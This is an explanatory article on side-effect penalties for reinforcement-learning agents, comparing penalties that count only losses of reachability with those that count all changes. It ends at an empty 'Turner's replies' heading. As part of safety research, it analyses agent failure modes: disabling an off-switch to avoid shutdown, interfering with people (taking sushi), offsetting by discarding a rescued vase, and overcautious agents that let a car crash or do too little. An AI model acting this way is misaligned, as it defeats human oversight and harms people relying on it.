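# Penalizing only losses of reachability or all changes in it

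## How a side-effect penalty is built

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways its task does not require. One family of these penalties measures how the agent's options change, by comparing what it can reach or achieve after acting with what it could have reached or achieved from some reference point, usually the outcome of doing nothing. An action can remove options and also open new ones. Researchers have disagreed about whether the penalty should apply only to losses or to gains as well, and the choice affects the agent's incentives.

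The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that its designer has defined.

### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in its path, and going through the vase is quicker than going around it. The robot's objective gives the vase zero weight, so the robot will probably knock it over to save even a little time.

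The designer could add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but nobody can list in advance every other harm the robot might cause, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons for seeking a general remedy. First, side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning), so a remedy for one task might carry over to others. Second, they expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

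A general remedy has to permit breakage that the task requires. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase case with that of a robot whose task is to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, but the second robot has to break some eggs to make an omelette, whereas the first can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer. The paper uses "side effect" to mean an effect that is unnecessary for achieving the objective, so the penalty should deter breaking the vase but permit breaking the eggs.

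### Reward minus penalty

At each time step t the world is in some state sₜ, which covers the agent's own position along with everything else. The agent chooses an action, and the state and the action together fix the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. One of the available actions is the no-op, the action of doing nothing, which is equivalent to the agent being off for one step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. With a side-effect penalty, the agent's total reward at time t is

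r − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ₜ is the baseline (the state with which the designer compares the current one), d is a measure of how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β is a positive number that sets how heavily the deviation counts.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote an agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ scales the penalty. They wanted u to have an upper bound that the agent could approach without much difficulty. Otherwise, a large enough gain in u could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

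Subtracting a penalty, unlike prohibiting a side effect, allows a large enough reward to outweigh the side effect. A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would block the omelette however large its reward. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each cause a deviation of 1, counted once, the detour around the vase reduces the reward by m, and the omelette brings a reward of g. The robot takes the detour if β is greater than m and cooks if β is less than g, so any β between m and g produces both desired behaviours.

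The measure d in this example does not distinguish necessary from unnecessary breakage. Only the sizes of the rewards separate the two, and if a detour reduced the agent's reward by more than an omelette added, no value of β would get both cases right. In practice the designer has to search for β. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) used the highest value at which the agent still completed its task.

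### Reachability and attainable utility

The remaining part of the penalty is d, the measure of change. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the agent for shifting their probabilities. Such measures depend on which quantities the designer picks and how they are encoded. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an environment with a spinning fan could count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how it is represented.

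Reachability measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Write N for the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state x to state y, with N infinite if it never arrives. Undiscounted reachability is the highest probability of arriving at all, over every policy the agent could follow:

R(x; y) = max over π of P(N < ∞)

In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, this is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it cannot. Discounted reachability also takes account of how long the trip lasts:

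R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In a deterministic world, if the fastest route takes n steps, the reachability is γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.73 and a state ten steps away has 0.35. The reachability of a state from itself is R(y; y) = 1. As γ approaches 1, the discounted values approach the undiscounted ones.

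The undiscounted and discounted measures of reachability treat repairable damage differently. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna discussed a vase that can be mended. The undiscounted measure gives no penalty for breaking it, since the agent can still reach every state in which the vase is whole. But those states are now further away, so the discounted measure counts the breakage as a partial loss.

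Arriving at a particular state is only one kind of goal. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, worked with attainable utility, the most reward an agent could obtain from a given state under a given reward function r:

V_r(x) = max over π of E[ r(x₀) + γ r(x₁) + γ² r(x₂) + … ]

where x₀ is the state x itself and x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow as the agent carries out π. If r pays 1 on the first arrival at a state y and nothing otherwise, V_r(x) equals the discounted reachability of y, so reachability is a special case. Other reward functions cover goals that no single state captures. In a factory, a machine that makes several kinds of widget contributes to the attainable utility of every reward function that pays for one of them, and breaking the machine lowers all of those values together. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method that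 Turner and his co-authors built on this quantity, penalizes changes in it across a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the designer supplies in addition to the one for the task.

Neither formula accounts for what people care about. Part of the original appeal was that a designer might avoid harm without first specifying human values. Krakovna told AXRP that she doubted a useful measure could do without any information about human preferences. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water were special in some way. A designer could include preferences by choosing which states count as distinct or by giving some states more weight than others.

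### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, s₀. Every change since then counts as deviation, whoever caused it. In a 2018 example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person eats sushi near an agent that has an unrelated task. Once the person has eaten the sushi, states that contain it are unreachable, and the agent receives the same penalty as if it had destroyed the sushi itself. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi away from the person. This is an example of interference, in which an agent prevents changes that other people or nature would have made so that it isn't penalized for them.

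The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein used a version in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. In the sushi case, the person eats the dish whether or not the agent acts, so the meal adds nothing to the deviation.

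Computing this baseline requires simulating events that never happened, and "doing nothing" may be hard to define outside a toy world. A robot carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive if it suddenly stops moving, as Amodei and colleagues observed. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

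The inaction baseline also creates an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing a good effect after being rewarded for it, to return to the baseline and lower the penalty. An agent might earn its reward by rescuing a vase from disposal and then throw the vase away, because the vase is gone in the inaction baseline. Whether this happens depends on whether d penalizes the rescue.

To prevent this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. Each comparison therefore starts from the agent's previous state. Once the vase is safe, the default is that it stays safe, so throwing it away would count as a new deviation. The stepwise baseline also never penalizes the no-op, and it penalizes an action's immediate effect only once, whereas the inaction baseline would penalize that effect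 at every step it lasted.

A baseline that looks back only one step can miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. The vase is still whole when the agent releases it, and by the time it reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent's latest action never appears to break anything. The usual fix is the inaction rollout. The designer uses a model of the environment to simulate a run of no-ops from both the current state and the baseline state, then compares the results. Just after the release, the vase breaks in the simulation from the current state but survives in the one from the baseline, so the agent is penalized for letting go.

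Attainable utility also needs rollouts because its definition assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step onwards. Turner and colleagues considered an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. At the first step, waiting looks almost as good as disabling the switch, because an agent that waits could still disable it at the second. If a rollout simulates the agent continuing to do nothing, the agent is shut down, and the comparison shows the full effect of disabling the switch.

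Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. From then on, the stepwise baseline includes the open door and the vase's future fall, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The inaction baseline does provide that incentive, because in it the door was never open. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, in the broad sense of undoing any of one's own effects, and here the designer wants it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the matter as unsolved and calls for a new baseline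 that would allow desirable offsetting and prevent the other kind. Krakovna, who had at first preferred the stepwise baseline, told AXRP that she had come to favour something closer to plain inaction, with a task reward designed so that the agent gains nothing by undoing the task.

### Comparing all states

Given a baseline, a designer could penalize the agent for losing the ability to return to it. This penalty stops being useful when the task itself requires something irreversible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid worlds for testing agents, includes one in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways, which leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can never restore the original arrangement. The penalty is therefore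 the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect", in which further damage adds no penalty once the baseline is out of reach.

Relative reachability, the measure that she and her colleagues proposed, averages over all states the reachability lost relative to the baseline. For example, suppose an agent's task is to do nothing in a world that contains only two vases, which it can break but not mend. This world has four states, and the table gives the undiscounted reachability of each.

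| State to reach | From both vases intact (the baseline) | After breaking vase 1 | After breaking both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Breaking vase 1 makes two of the four states unreachable, and breaking vase 2 as well makes a third unreachable, so the loss grows with the damage. If the designer looked only at the top row, breaking the second vase would add no penalty.

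Discounting makes some reachability values in the same example rise. The state in which only vase 1 is broken is one step from the baseline, so its reachability is γ, which rises to 1 once the agent breaks vase 1. The reachability of the state with both vases broken rises from γ² to γ, because that state is now one step away instead of two. Other increases are far more welcome. When an agent saves a vase that would otherwise have been smashed, every state with that vase intact becomes reachable, whereas its reachability from the inaction baseline is 0. The designer therefore has to decide, in addition to choosing a baseline and a definition of reachability, whether and how much to penalize the agent for making a state more reachable.

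## Four ways to count a change in reachability

In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues treated relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as members of one family, which they called value-difference measures. Each member has the form

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is an aim from a list of possible aims, and Vₓ(s) measures how well the agent could achieve x from state s. The difference inside f is the baseline value minus the current value, so it is positive when the agent has become less able to achieve x and negative when it has become more able. The function f converts each difference into a penalty, and the weight wₓ sets how much that penalty counts in the total.

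In relative reachability, the aims are the states of the world, Vₓ(s) is the reachability R(s; x), and every weight is 1 divided by the number of states. In attainable utility preservation, the aims are the auxiliary reward functions, and Vₓ is attainable utility. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes the weights in this method as fixed and equal, while Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe dividing by the total attainable utility that the agent would have after a no-op. Turner and colleagues used that division in their experiments. It makes the penalty independent of the units of reward, so doubling all the auxiliary rewards leaves the penalty unchanged.

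The two methods also use different functions f. Relative reachability uses max(difference, 0), which penalizes only losses, and attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value, which penalizes any change. Krakovna and colleagues described this choice as independent of the others, so a designer can also penalize every change in reachability, or only losses of attainable utility. To test the effect of f, Turner and colleagues built an agent that penalized only losses of attainable utility but was otherwise identical to their own.

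Since f depends only on the direction and size of a change, it can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases more of a harmless gas such as oxygen. The designer has to correct for this when choosing aims and weights.

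### Losses, gains and their combinations

Write δ for the baseline value minus the current value of a single aim. Four functions cover the options that matter here:

- Truncated: f(δ) = max(δ, 0), which counts only losses.
- Symmetric: f(δ) = |δ|, which counts losses and gains equally.
- Increases-only: f(δ) = max(−δ, 0), which counts only gains.
- Signed: f(δ) = δ, which counts losses as positive and gains as negative, so that they can cancel.

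Krakovna and colleagues discussed the truncated and symmetric functions. A later revision of attainable utility preservation uses the increases-only function. The signed function is useful mainly for showing what goes wrong when gains and losses offset each other.

Let L be the weighted sum of the losses and G the weighted sum of the gains. The truncated penalty is L, the symmetric penalty is L + G, the increases-only penalty is G, and the signed penalty is L − G.

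### The two-vase example

The world with two unmendable vases, described above, has four states: s1 (both vases intact), s2 (vase 1 broken), s3 (vase 2 broken) and s4 (both broken). The numbers label states, not times. With undiscounted reachability, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can reach. From s3, for example, it can reach only s3 and s4. Each state has a weight of 1/4.

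| What the agent does | Current state | Baseline | Truncated | Symmetric | Increases-only | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks vase 1 | s2 | s1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Prevents vase 1 from breaking | s1 | s2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Breaks vase 1 where vase 2 would have broken | s2 | s3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

When the agent breaks vase 1, it loses access to s1 and s3. Each loss has a weight of 1/4, so the total loss is 1/2. If it instead prevents the vase from breaking, it keeps access to both states, which it would otherwise have lost, and this counts as a gain of 1/2.

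The bottom row describes a swap. If the agent had done nothing, vase 2 would have broken. The agent saves vase 2 but breaks vase 1. Compared with the baseline, it loses access to s3 and gains access to s2, while s4 is reachable either way, so L and G are both 1/4.

Krakovna and colleagues give the truncated figures for breaking vase 1, which are 1/2 against s1 and 1/4 against s3. (The 2018 version of their paper has 2 and 1 because it added up the losses without dividing by the number of states.) The other ten entries follow from the definitions.

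The symmetric penalty is 1/2 in all three rows, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer saving a vase to smashing one, or either of these to trading one vase for another. This follows from its definition, because swapping the current state and the baseline does not change any absolute difference. The same swap turns the truncated penalty into the increases-only penalty and reverses the sign of the signed penalty. The main dispute over whether to use the truncated or the symmetric penalty is whether a designer should want to penalize causing an event and preventing it equally.

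These figures don't depend on there being exactly two vases. In a world with n vases, breaking one puts half of the 2ⁿ states out of reach, and a swap makes one quarter of them unreachable and a different quarter reachable. The truncated penalty is lower for the swap than for plain breakage because half of the states were already unreachable in the baseline, so breaking vase 1 could remove only half of those that were left.

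### The term that separates symmetric from truncated

For any number δ,

|δ| = 2 · max(δ, 0) − δ

If δ is positive, the right-hand side is 2δ − δ, and if δ is negative it is 0 − δ. Multiplying by the weights and adding over all states gives

symmetric penalty = 2 × truncated penalty + [A(sₜ) − A(s′ₜ)]

where A(s) is the average reachability of all states from s. The bracket is the agent's net gain in average reachability over the baseline, or G − L.

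In the two-vase world, A is 1 for s1, 1/2 for s2 and s3, and 1/4 for s4. Breaking vase 1 gives 2 × 1/2 + (1/2 − 1) = 1/2. Preventing the break gives 0 + (1 − 1/2) = 1/2. The swap gives 2 × 1/4 + (1/2 − 1/2) = 1/2. All three match the table.

Average reachability measures the agent's overall ability. In a deterministic, undiscounted world, it is the fraction of states the agent can still reach. If the aims are reward functions with equal weights, the change in this average is the change in average attainable utility, which is a common measure of power. A symmetric penalty therefore equals twice the truncated penalty plus a penalty for becoming more able overall.

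The factor of 2 matters little by itself, since the designer sets the scale β. A fair comparison is between a symmetric penalty with scale β and a truncated penalty with scale 2β. Both are β/2 for the swap, where overall ability doesn't change. For preventing a break, the symmetric penalty is β/2 and the truncated penalty is zero. For breaking a vase, the symmetric penalty is β/2 and the truncated penalty is β. The symmetric penalty is smaller here because the extra term rewards the agent for becoming less able. So a designer who penalizes gained ability in this way also halves the penalty for plain destruction, unless they raise β to compensate.

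### Where gains come from

The functions often give the same value. Suppose the world is deterministic, reachability is undiscounted, and the agent could have travelled from the baseline state to its current state. Then it could have reached from the baseline everything it can reach now, by passing through the current state. No state has become more reachable, so G is 0 and the truncated, symmetric and signed penalties all equal L.

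Under these assumptions, gains never appear with the starting state as the baseline, because the agent reached its current state from there. They also never appear with either inaction baseline in a world that changes only when the agent acts, because the inaction baseline is then the starting state and the stepwise baseline is the agent's previous state. A gain requires the baseline to follow a different course of events, after which the agent's current state can no longer be reached. Preventing a break and swapping the vases both meet this condition, since a broken vase cannot be mended. The choice of f is therefore independent of the baseline by definition, but whether it has any effect depends on the baseline and on what happens in the world without the agent.

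### Compensated destruction

The table shows two defects in a signed penalty. One is that its value for preventing a break is −1/2. Because the agent's total reward is r − β · d, the agent would receive a bonus of β/2 for keeping options open that would otherwise have closed, whatever its task was. Setting negative totals to zero would remove this bonus.

That repair does not fix the other defect. In the swap, the signed penalty is 0 because the gain of s2 cancels the loss of s3, although vase 1 is broken and would have been whole if the agent had done nothing. The truncated penalty counts the loss because it applies max(δ, 0) to each state before adding. If a designer adds first and truncates afterwards, an agent can destroy one thing and avoid the penalty by making something else reachable.

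Krakovna and colleagues made the same objection to penalties based on empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the resulting future state. This is the most information, in bits, that the agent could transmit through its choice of actions to someone who saw only the resulting state. In a world without randomness, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent's actions can produce. In the two-vase world, an agent with two steps and the option of waiting has an empowerment of 2 bits in s1, 1 bit in s2 and s3, and 0 bits in s4.

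Krakovna and colleagues expected an agent that maximized empowerment to avoid irreversible damage, because damage reduces the number of states it can reliably reach. They also expected it to stop other people's irreversible actions. Penalizing only the reduction in empowerment relative to the baseline would remove this incentive to interfere, but gains in empowerment could still cancel losses. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. If the agent takes the sushi off and puts a vase in its place, the vase is destroyed and the sushi survives. The agent's empowerment could be the same as if it had done nothing, and it would then receive no penalty for the loss of the vase. In the vase swap, s2 and s3 both have an empowerment of 1 bit, so the reduction is also zero.

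One repair Krakovna and colleagues considered was to measure empowerment only over states reachable from the baseline. In the swap, those states are s3 and s4. The agent could have reached both from s3, which gives 1 bit of empowerment, but it can reach only s4 from s2, which gives 0 bits, so the loss is visible again. Discarding states that were unreachable from the baseline amounts to ignoring gains, so this repair is another form of the truncated penalty. They noted that it doesn't extend easily to worlds with chance events, where a state may be reachable only some of the time.

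A measure of ability built from goals also fails to detect swaps. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of a person's power that starts from the probability that the person would attain each of a set of goals if they pursued it. The measure raises each probability to a chosen exponent, adds the results and takes the logarithm. With one goal for each state of the two-vase world and a person who plans perfectly, every probability is 0 or 1, and the measure gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 bits, the same values as empowerment. One of the measure's axioms is neutrality to goal labels, so the total cannot depend on which goals are attainable, and that is all a swap changes.

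In richer settings the two measures give different results. Empowerment doesn't depend on goals, so it can rate an interface highly for giving a person fine control over details irrelevant to all of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found in simulations of random one-step environments that the scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for worlds with finitely many states. High empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward function if the distribution of possible rewards favours no direction over another. Otherwise, a state with high empowerment may offer no such ability. Average reachability with equal weights is open to a similar criticism as a measure of useful ability, although the designer can change the weights.

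Researchers have also disagreed about whether to increase or decrease an agent's overall ability. According to Turner and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered minimizing empowerment, on the grounds that side effects tend to be larger when an agent has more control. Turner and colleagues objected that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the agent's actions. The net-gain term in the symmetric penalty also favors less ability, but the symmetric penalty counts every individual loss as well.

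### The effect of discounting

With undiscounted reachability, L is 0 whenever the agent can return to the baseline state, as with a vase that can be mended. If the agent could also have reached its current state from the baseline, G is 0 too, and so are all four penalties. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with an undiscounted penalty accidentally pushed the sushi off the belt in a small fraction of episodes. It had no incentive to put the sushi back, because it could still reach the baseline. The researchers expected that discounting could correct this.

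With discounting, both the truncated and the symmetric penalty respond to reversible actions. The table below uses γ = 0.8 and adds two worlds of two states each. In one, breaking a vase takes one step and mending it takes two. In the other, switching a lamp on or off takes one step.

| What the agent does | Truncated | Symmetric | Increases-only | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks vase 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
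| Prevents vase 1 from breaking | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.45 | −0.36 |
| Breaks vase 1 where vase 2 would have broken | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Breaks the mendable vase | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Switches on the lamp | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first truncated entry is one value of Krakovna and colleagues' general formula, (1 + γ)/4, which approaches the undiscounted 1/2 as γ approaches 1. Their discounted figure for the swap is 1/4 for every γ, because each state lost there goes from immediately available to unreachable, and each state gained does the reverse.

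Before the agent breaks the mendable vase, the intact state has a reachability of 1 and the broken state 0.8. Afterwards, the intact state is two steps away, with a reachability of 0.64, and the broken state has a reachability of 1. Weighting the loss of 0.36 and the gain of 0.2 by 1/2 each gives the 0.18 and 0.10 in the table. Switching the lamp causes equal losses and gains in reachability, so the agent's overall ability stays the same and the symmetric penalty is twice the truncated one. The signed penalty is 0, so it fails to penalize switching the lamp, just as it fails to penalize the vase swap.

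Discounting also produces gains in reachability in worlds where nothing happens without the agent. Suppose a key lies two steps away and opens a room two steps beyond it. Without discounting, picking up the key doesn't add to what the agent can reach, because it could already fetch the key and go in. With γ = 0.8, picking up the key raises the room's reachability from 0.41 to 0.64. If the current state is k steps from the baseline, no state's reachability can exceed its baseline value by more than 1 − γᵏ, so these gains shrink as γ approaches 1.

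Discounting raises the truncated penalty for preventing a break from 0 to 0.09. With vase 1 intact, the states in which it is broken are one step further away than if it had broken, and the penalty counts that extra distance as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar penalty, proportional to 1 − γ, for an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt. Discounting therefore weakens the sharpest difference between the truncated and symmetric penalties, although at γ = 0.8 the symmetric penalty for the rescue is still six times as large.

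Even walking across a room changes the distance to every other state, so a discounted penalty of any of these kinds except the signed one will usually be positive. Turner and colleagues found that low values of γ produced a substantial penalty for movement in their gridworlds. At their default of 0.996, one extra step lowers a state's reachability by only 0.4 per cent.

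## The case for counting only losses

Much of the work that people want from an agent creates new options or protects existing ones. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, gave the examples of curing cancer and inventing the internet, where the point is what people can do afterwards. An agent with a symmetric penalty is penalized for such gains, so it will sometimes do nothing when it should act, or choose a worse plan than safety requires. Krakovna has argued along these lines since 2018 and proposes penalizing only losses.

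The argument applies more directly to protecting options than to creating them. Stopping a vase from breaking counts as a gain with or without discounting. But if the agent could have invented a tool anyway, the tool counts as a gain only with discounting, like the key in the earlier example. Most of the dispute has therefore been about prevention.

### Causing an event and preventing it

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) criticized symmetric measures in the first version of their relative reachability paper, later retitled *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They listed several properties that a measure of side effects should have, including that irreversible effects should incur higher penalties than reversible ones (Property 3).

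In one of their examples, the agent's task is to save a vase on a conveyor belt, which will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The baseline, in which the agent does nothing, therefore contains a broken vase. The rescue is reversible because the agent could still put the vase back on the belt and let it break. An agent that smashes a vase that would otherwise have survived can never return to its baseline, so Property 3 requires a higher penalty for the smashing than for the rescue.

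A symmetric measure cannot satisfy this requirement because it penalizes both equally. The symmetric measures Krakovna and her colleagues had in mind were distances between states, such as the number of variables that differ between them. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner proposed a few months later, has the same fault. Undiscounted relative reachability meets the requirement because it does not penalize the rescue.

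At first, Krakovna also thought that Property 3 was necessary to prevent offsetting. By autumn 2018, in an exchange with Turner about his method, she had concluded that offsetting comes from penalizing the same action again at later steps, which the stepwise baseline avoids whichever function the designer chooses. In the two-vase world, a symmetric penalty with the plain inaction baseline would add up to 5β over ten steps with a rescued vase intact. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue once, by β/2, and would add another β/2 if the agent then broke the vase.

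This concession narrows the case for counting only losses, because a designer worried only about offsetting can keep the symmetric function and change the baseline. Krakovna still thought a measure should distinguish causing an event from preventing it, especially when the event is irreversible. Her remaining objection concerns the moment when the agent decides whether to prevent something.

Turner replied that, in practice, causing harm would be penalized more than preventing it. People who disapproved of an action would be more likely to switch the agent off, and a shutdown would sharply change what the agent could achieve. He thought this effect was probably strong, though he did not know how far a designer could rely on it. Filan, who joined the discussion, objected that the effect depends on what people notice, since an agent might cause a disaster without anyone learning that it was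 responsible.

Filan also described an agent that foresees a natural disaster which people will avert only if it warns them. The warning would change the outcome by about as much as causing a similar disaster would. He concluded that a limit on impact loose enough to permit the warning would also permit causing the disaster. Turner answered that an agent tasked with protecting people would get no reward for harming them, and that saving humanity from large disasters was not a job for a low-impact agent anyway. Filan replied that designers want an impact penalty precisely for cases in which the task reward turns out to favour something extreme, so they cannot count on that reward to rule it out.

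Switching to a truncated penalty would not settle every case of this kind. Filan mentioned an earthquake in California that disrupts the work of the engineers who supervise the agent. If the engineers restrict what the agent can do, it will have fewer options if it protects them than if it doesn't. A truncated penalty based on the agent's own abilities would count this as a loss. Krakovna's argument works when the agent's options rise and fall with everyone else's, as with the vase, but not when protecting people keeps the agent under control.

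### An agent that does too little

Turner first set out attainable utility preservation in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). He distinguished two kinds of impact and wanted to penalize both. The first is opportunity cost, which arises because resources that an agent commits to its goal are no longer available for other goals. Painting a few cars pink has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars leaves almost no resources for anything else. The second is an increase in the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He called this instrumental convergence because it would be useful to agents with very different goals.

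Krakovna wanted to penalize only losses of reachability. She worried that penalizing gains would "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety required. A penalty on gains discourages the agent from removing anything in its way, whether that is an instruction from its supervisor or just an obstacle.

The symmetric penalty can distort a choice between two harmless plans. Suppose a warehouse is about to flood, which would put 40 per cent of all states out of reach. An agent that must keep some goods dry can build a barrier that protects the whole building, for a reward of 30, or carry the goods upstairs, for a reward of 25. The barrier keeps all the threatened states reachable, while carrying the goods preserves only a quarter of them, or 10 per cent of all states. With β = 100 and each change counted once, the symmetric penalty is 40 for the barrier and 10 for carrying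 the goods, so the agent carries the goods and lets the rest of the building flood. Neither plan destroys anything, so the truncated penalty is zero for both and the agent builds the barrier.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, imagined a penalty on changes in what people, rather than the agent, could achieve. An agent with such a penalty would never help anybody, because helping people makes them more able to get what they want. Turner's method used the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's, so Shah expected it to have the same fault to the extent that the proxy was accurate. Turner again answered that human approval would make the penalty less symmetric in practice.

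Shah also pointed out that a penalty set above the permitted maximum for every action except the no-op would meet almost all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure. The agent would be perfectly safe but would never do anything. A symmetric penalty could therefore do well on Turner's criteria even if Krakovna was right about its drawbacks. This isn't an argument against symmetry itself, because a designer could make a truncated penalty useless in the same way.

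Krakovna and Turner also had different uses in mind. Krakovna doubted that low impact was the right aim, because the point of building a highly capable AI system is to have "high beneficial impact". At the time, Turner imagined an agent in a laboratory that would answer technical questions and help researchers design something better. He was pleased that such an agent would do little to improve itself. If a penalty makes an agent timid, that is a minor problem in a laboratory but a serious one for a system that has to act in the world.

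Krakovna wasn't certain how much the symmetric penalty would reduce capability, and she said finding out might take experiments in more complex environments. She thought it might not be necessary to settle the disagreement about gains, because either method can use either function.

### The car on the motorway

Krakovna's most detailed example was an agent driving a car along a motorway. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so with the stepwise baseline every step on the road counts as preventing a crash. She kept the reward for arriving the same and made the crash worse, for instance by adding people at the roadside. At some point the penalty for staying on the road exceeds the reward for arriving, and the agent prefers to do nothing.

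To illustrate the threshold, suppose the trip takes 20 steps, arriving earns a reward of 50, β = 100, and a no-op at any step causes an immediate crash. Suppose also that reachability is undiscounted and that the agent can reach from the road everything it could reach from the wreck. If a crash would put a fraction p of all states out of reach, each step on the road counts as a gain of p. The symmetric penalty for the whole trip is then 20 × 100 × p, or 2000p.

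| States a crash would remove | Symmetric penalty per step | Penalty for the trip | Reward minus penalty | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 30 | Drives |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 50 | 0 | Has no preference |
| 5% | 5 | 100 | −50 | Lets the car crash |

Letting the car crash brings no reward, and it incurs no penalty because the stepwise baseline never penalizes the no-op. The agent therefore compares the fourth column with zero. It has a stronger reason to allow the crash when the crash would be worse.

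A truncated penalty is zero in every row when the agent stays on the road, because the agent loses nothing it would have had after a crash. It therefore drives and earns the full 50. Doubling β to compare the two functions fairly leaves the penalty at zero.

The result depends on the agent already being on the road. If the car were still parked and doing nothing were safe, an agent that foresaw a penalty of 100 would stay at home. The danger arises when the stakes rise during the trip. Suppose the first part of the road is empty and a crowd then appears at the roadside, so a crash would now remove 5 per cent of states. With more than ten steps left, finishing the trip would incur a penalty of more than 50, and the agent would let go of the wheel.

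The example is much weaker with inaction rollouts, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed later. These compare the two simulated runs of no-ops at every future step, weighting the step k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the agent steers for one step and then does nothing, the car crashes one step later, so the two runs differ only at the first comparison, where the weight is 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for the trip falls from 2000p to 200p, and the agent lets the car crash only if that would remove more than a quarter of all states. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 20p, which can never reach 50.

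As Krakovna said, the penalty is still proportional to how bad the crash would be. A longer trip or a smaller reward would bring the problem back, but these figures would not lead an agent with rollouts to crash at 5 per cent.

Rollouts reduce the penalty much less when a rescue is lasting. Once the agent has taken a vase off the conveyor belt, the vase stays whole in one simulated run and is broken in the other from the moment it would have fallen. If the vase was about to fall, the weights on the remaining steps add up to nearly 1, and the symmetric penalty is close to its full size. Although the car example is more alarming, the vase is therefore better evidence for Krakovna's objection.

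### Turner's replies

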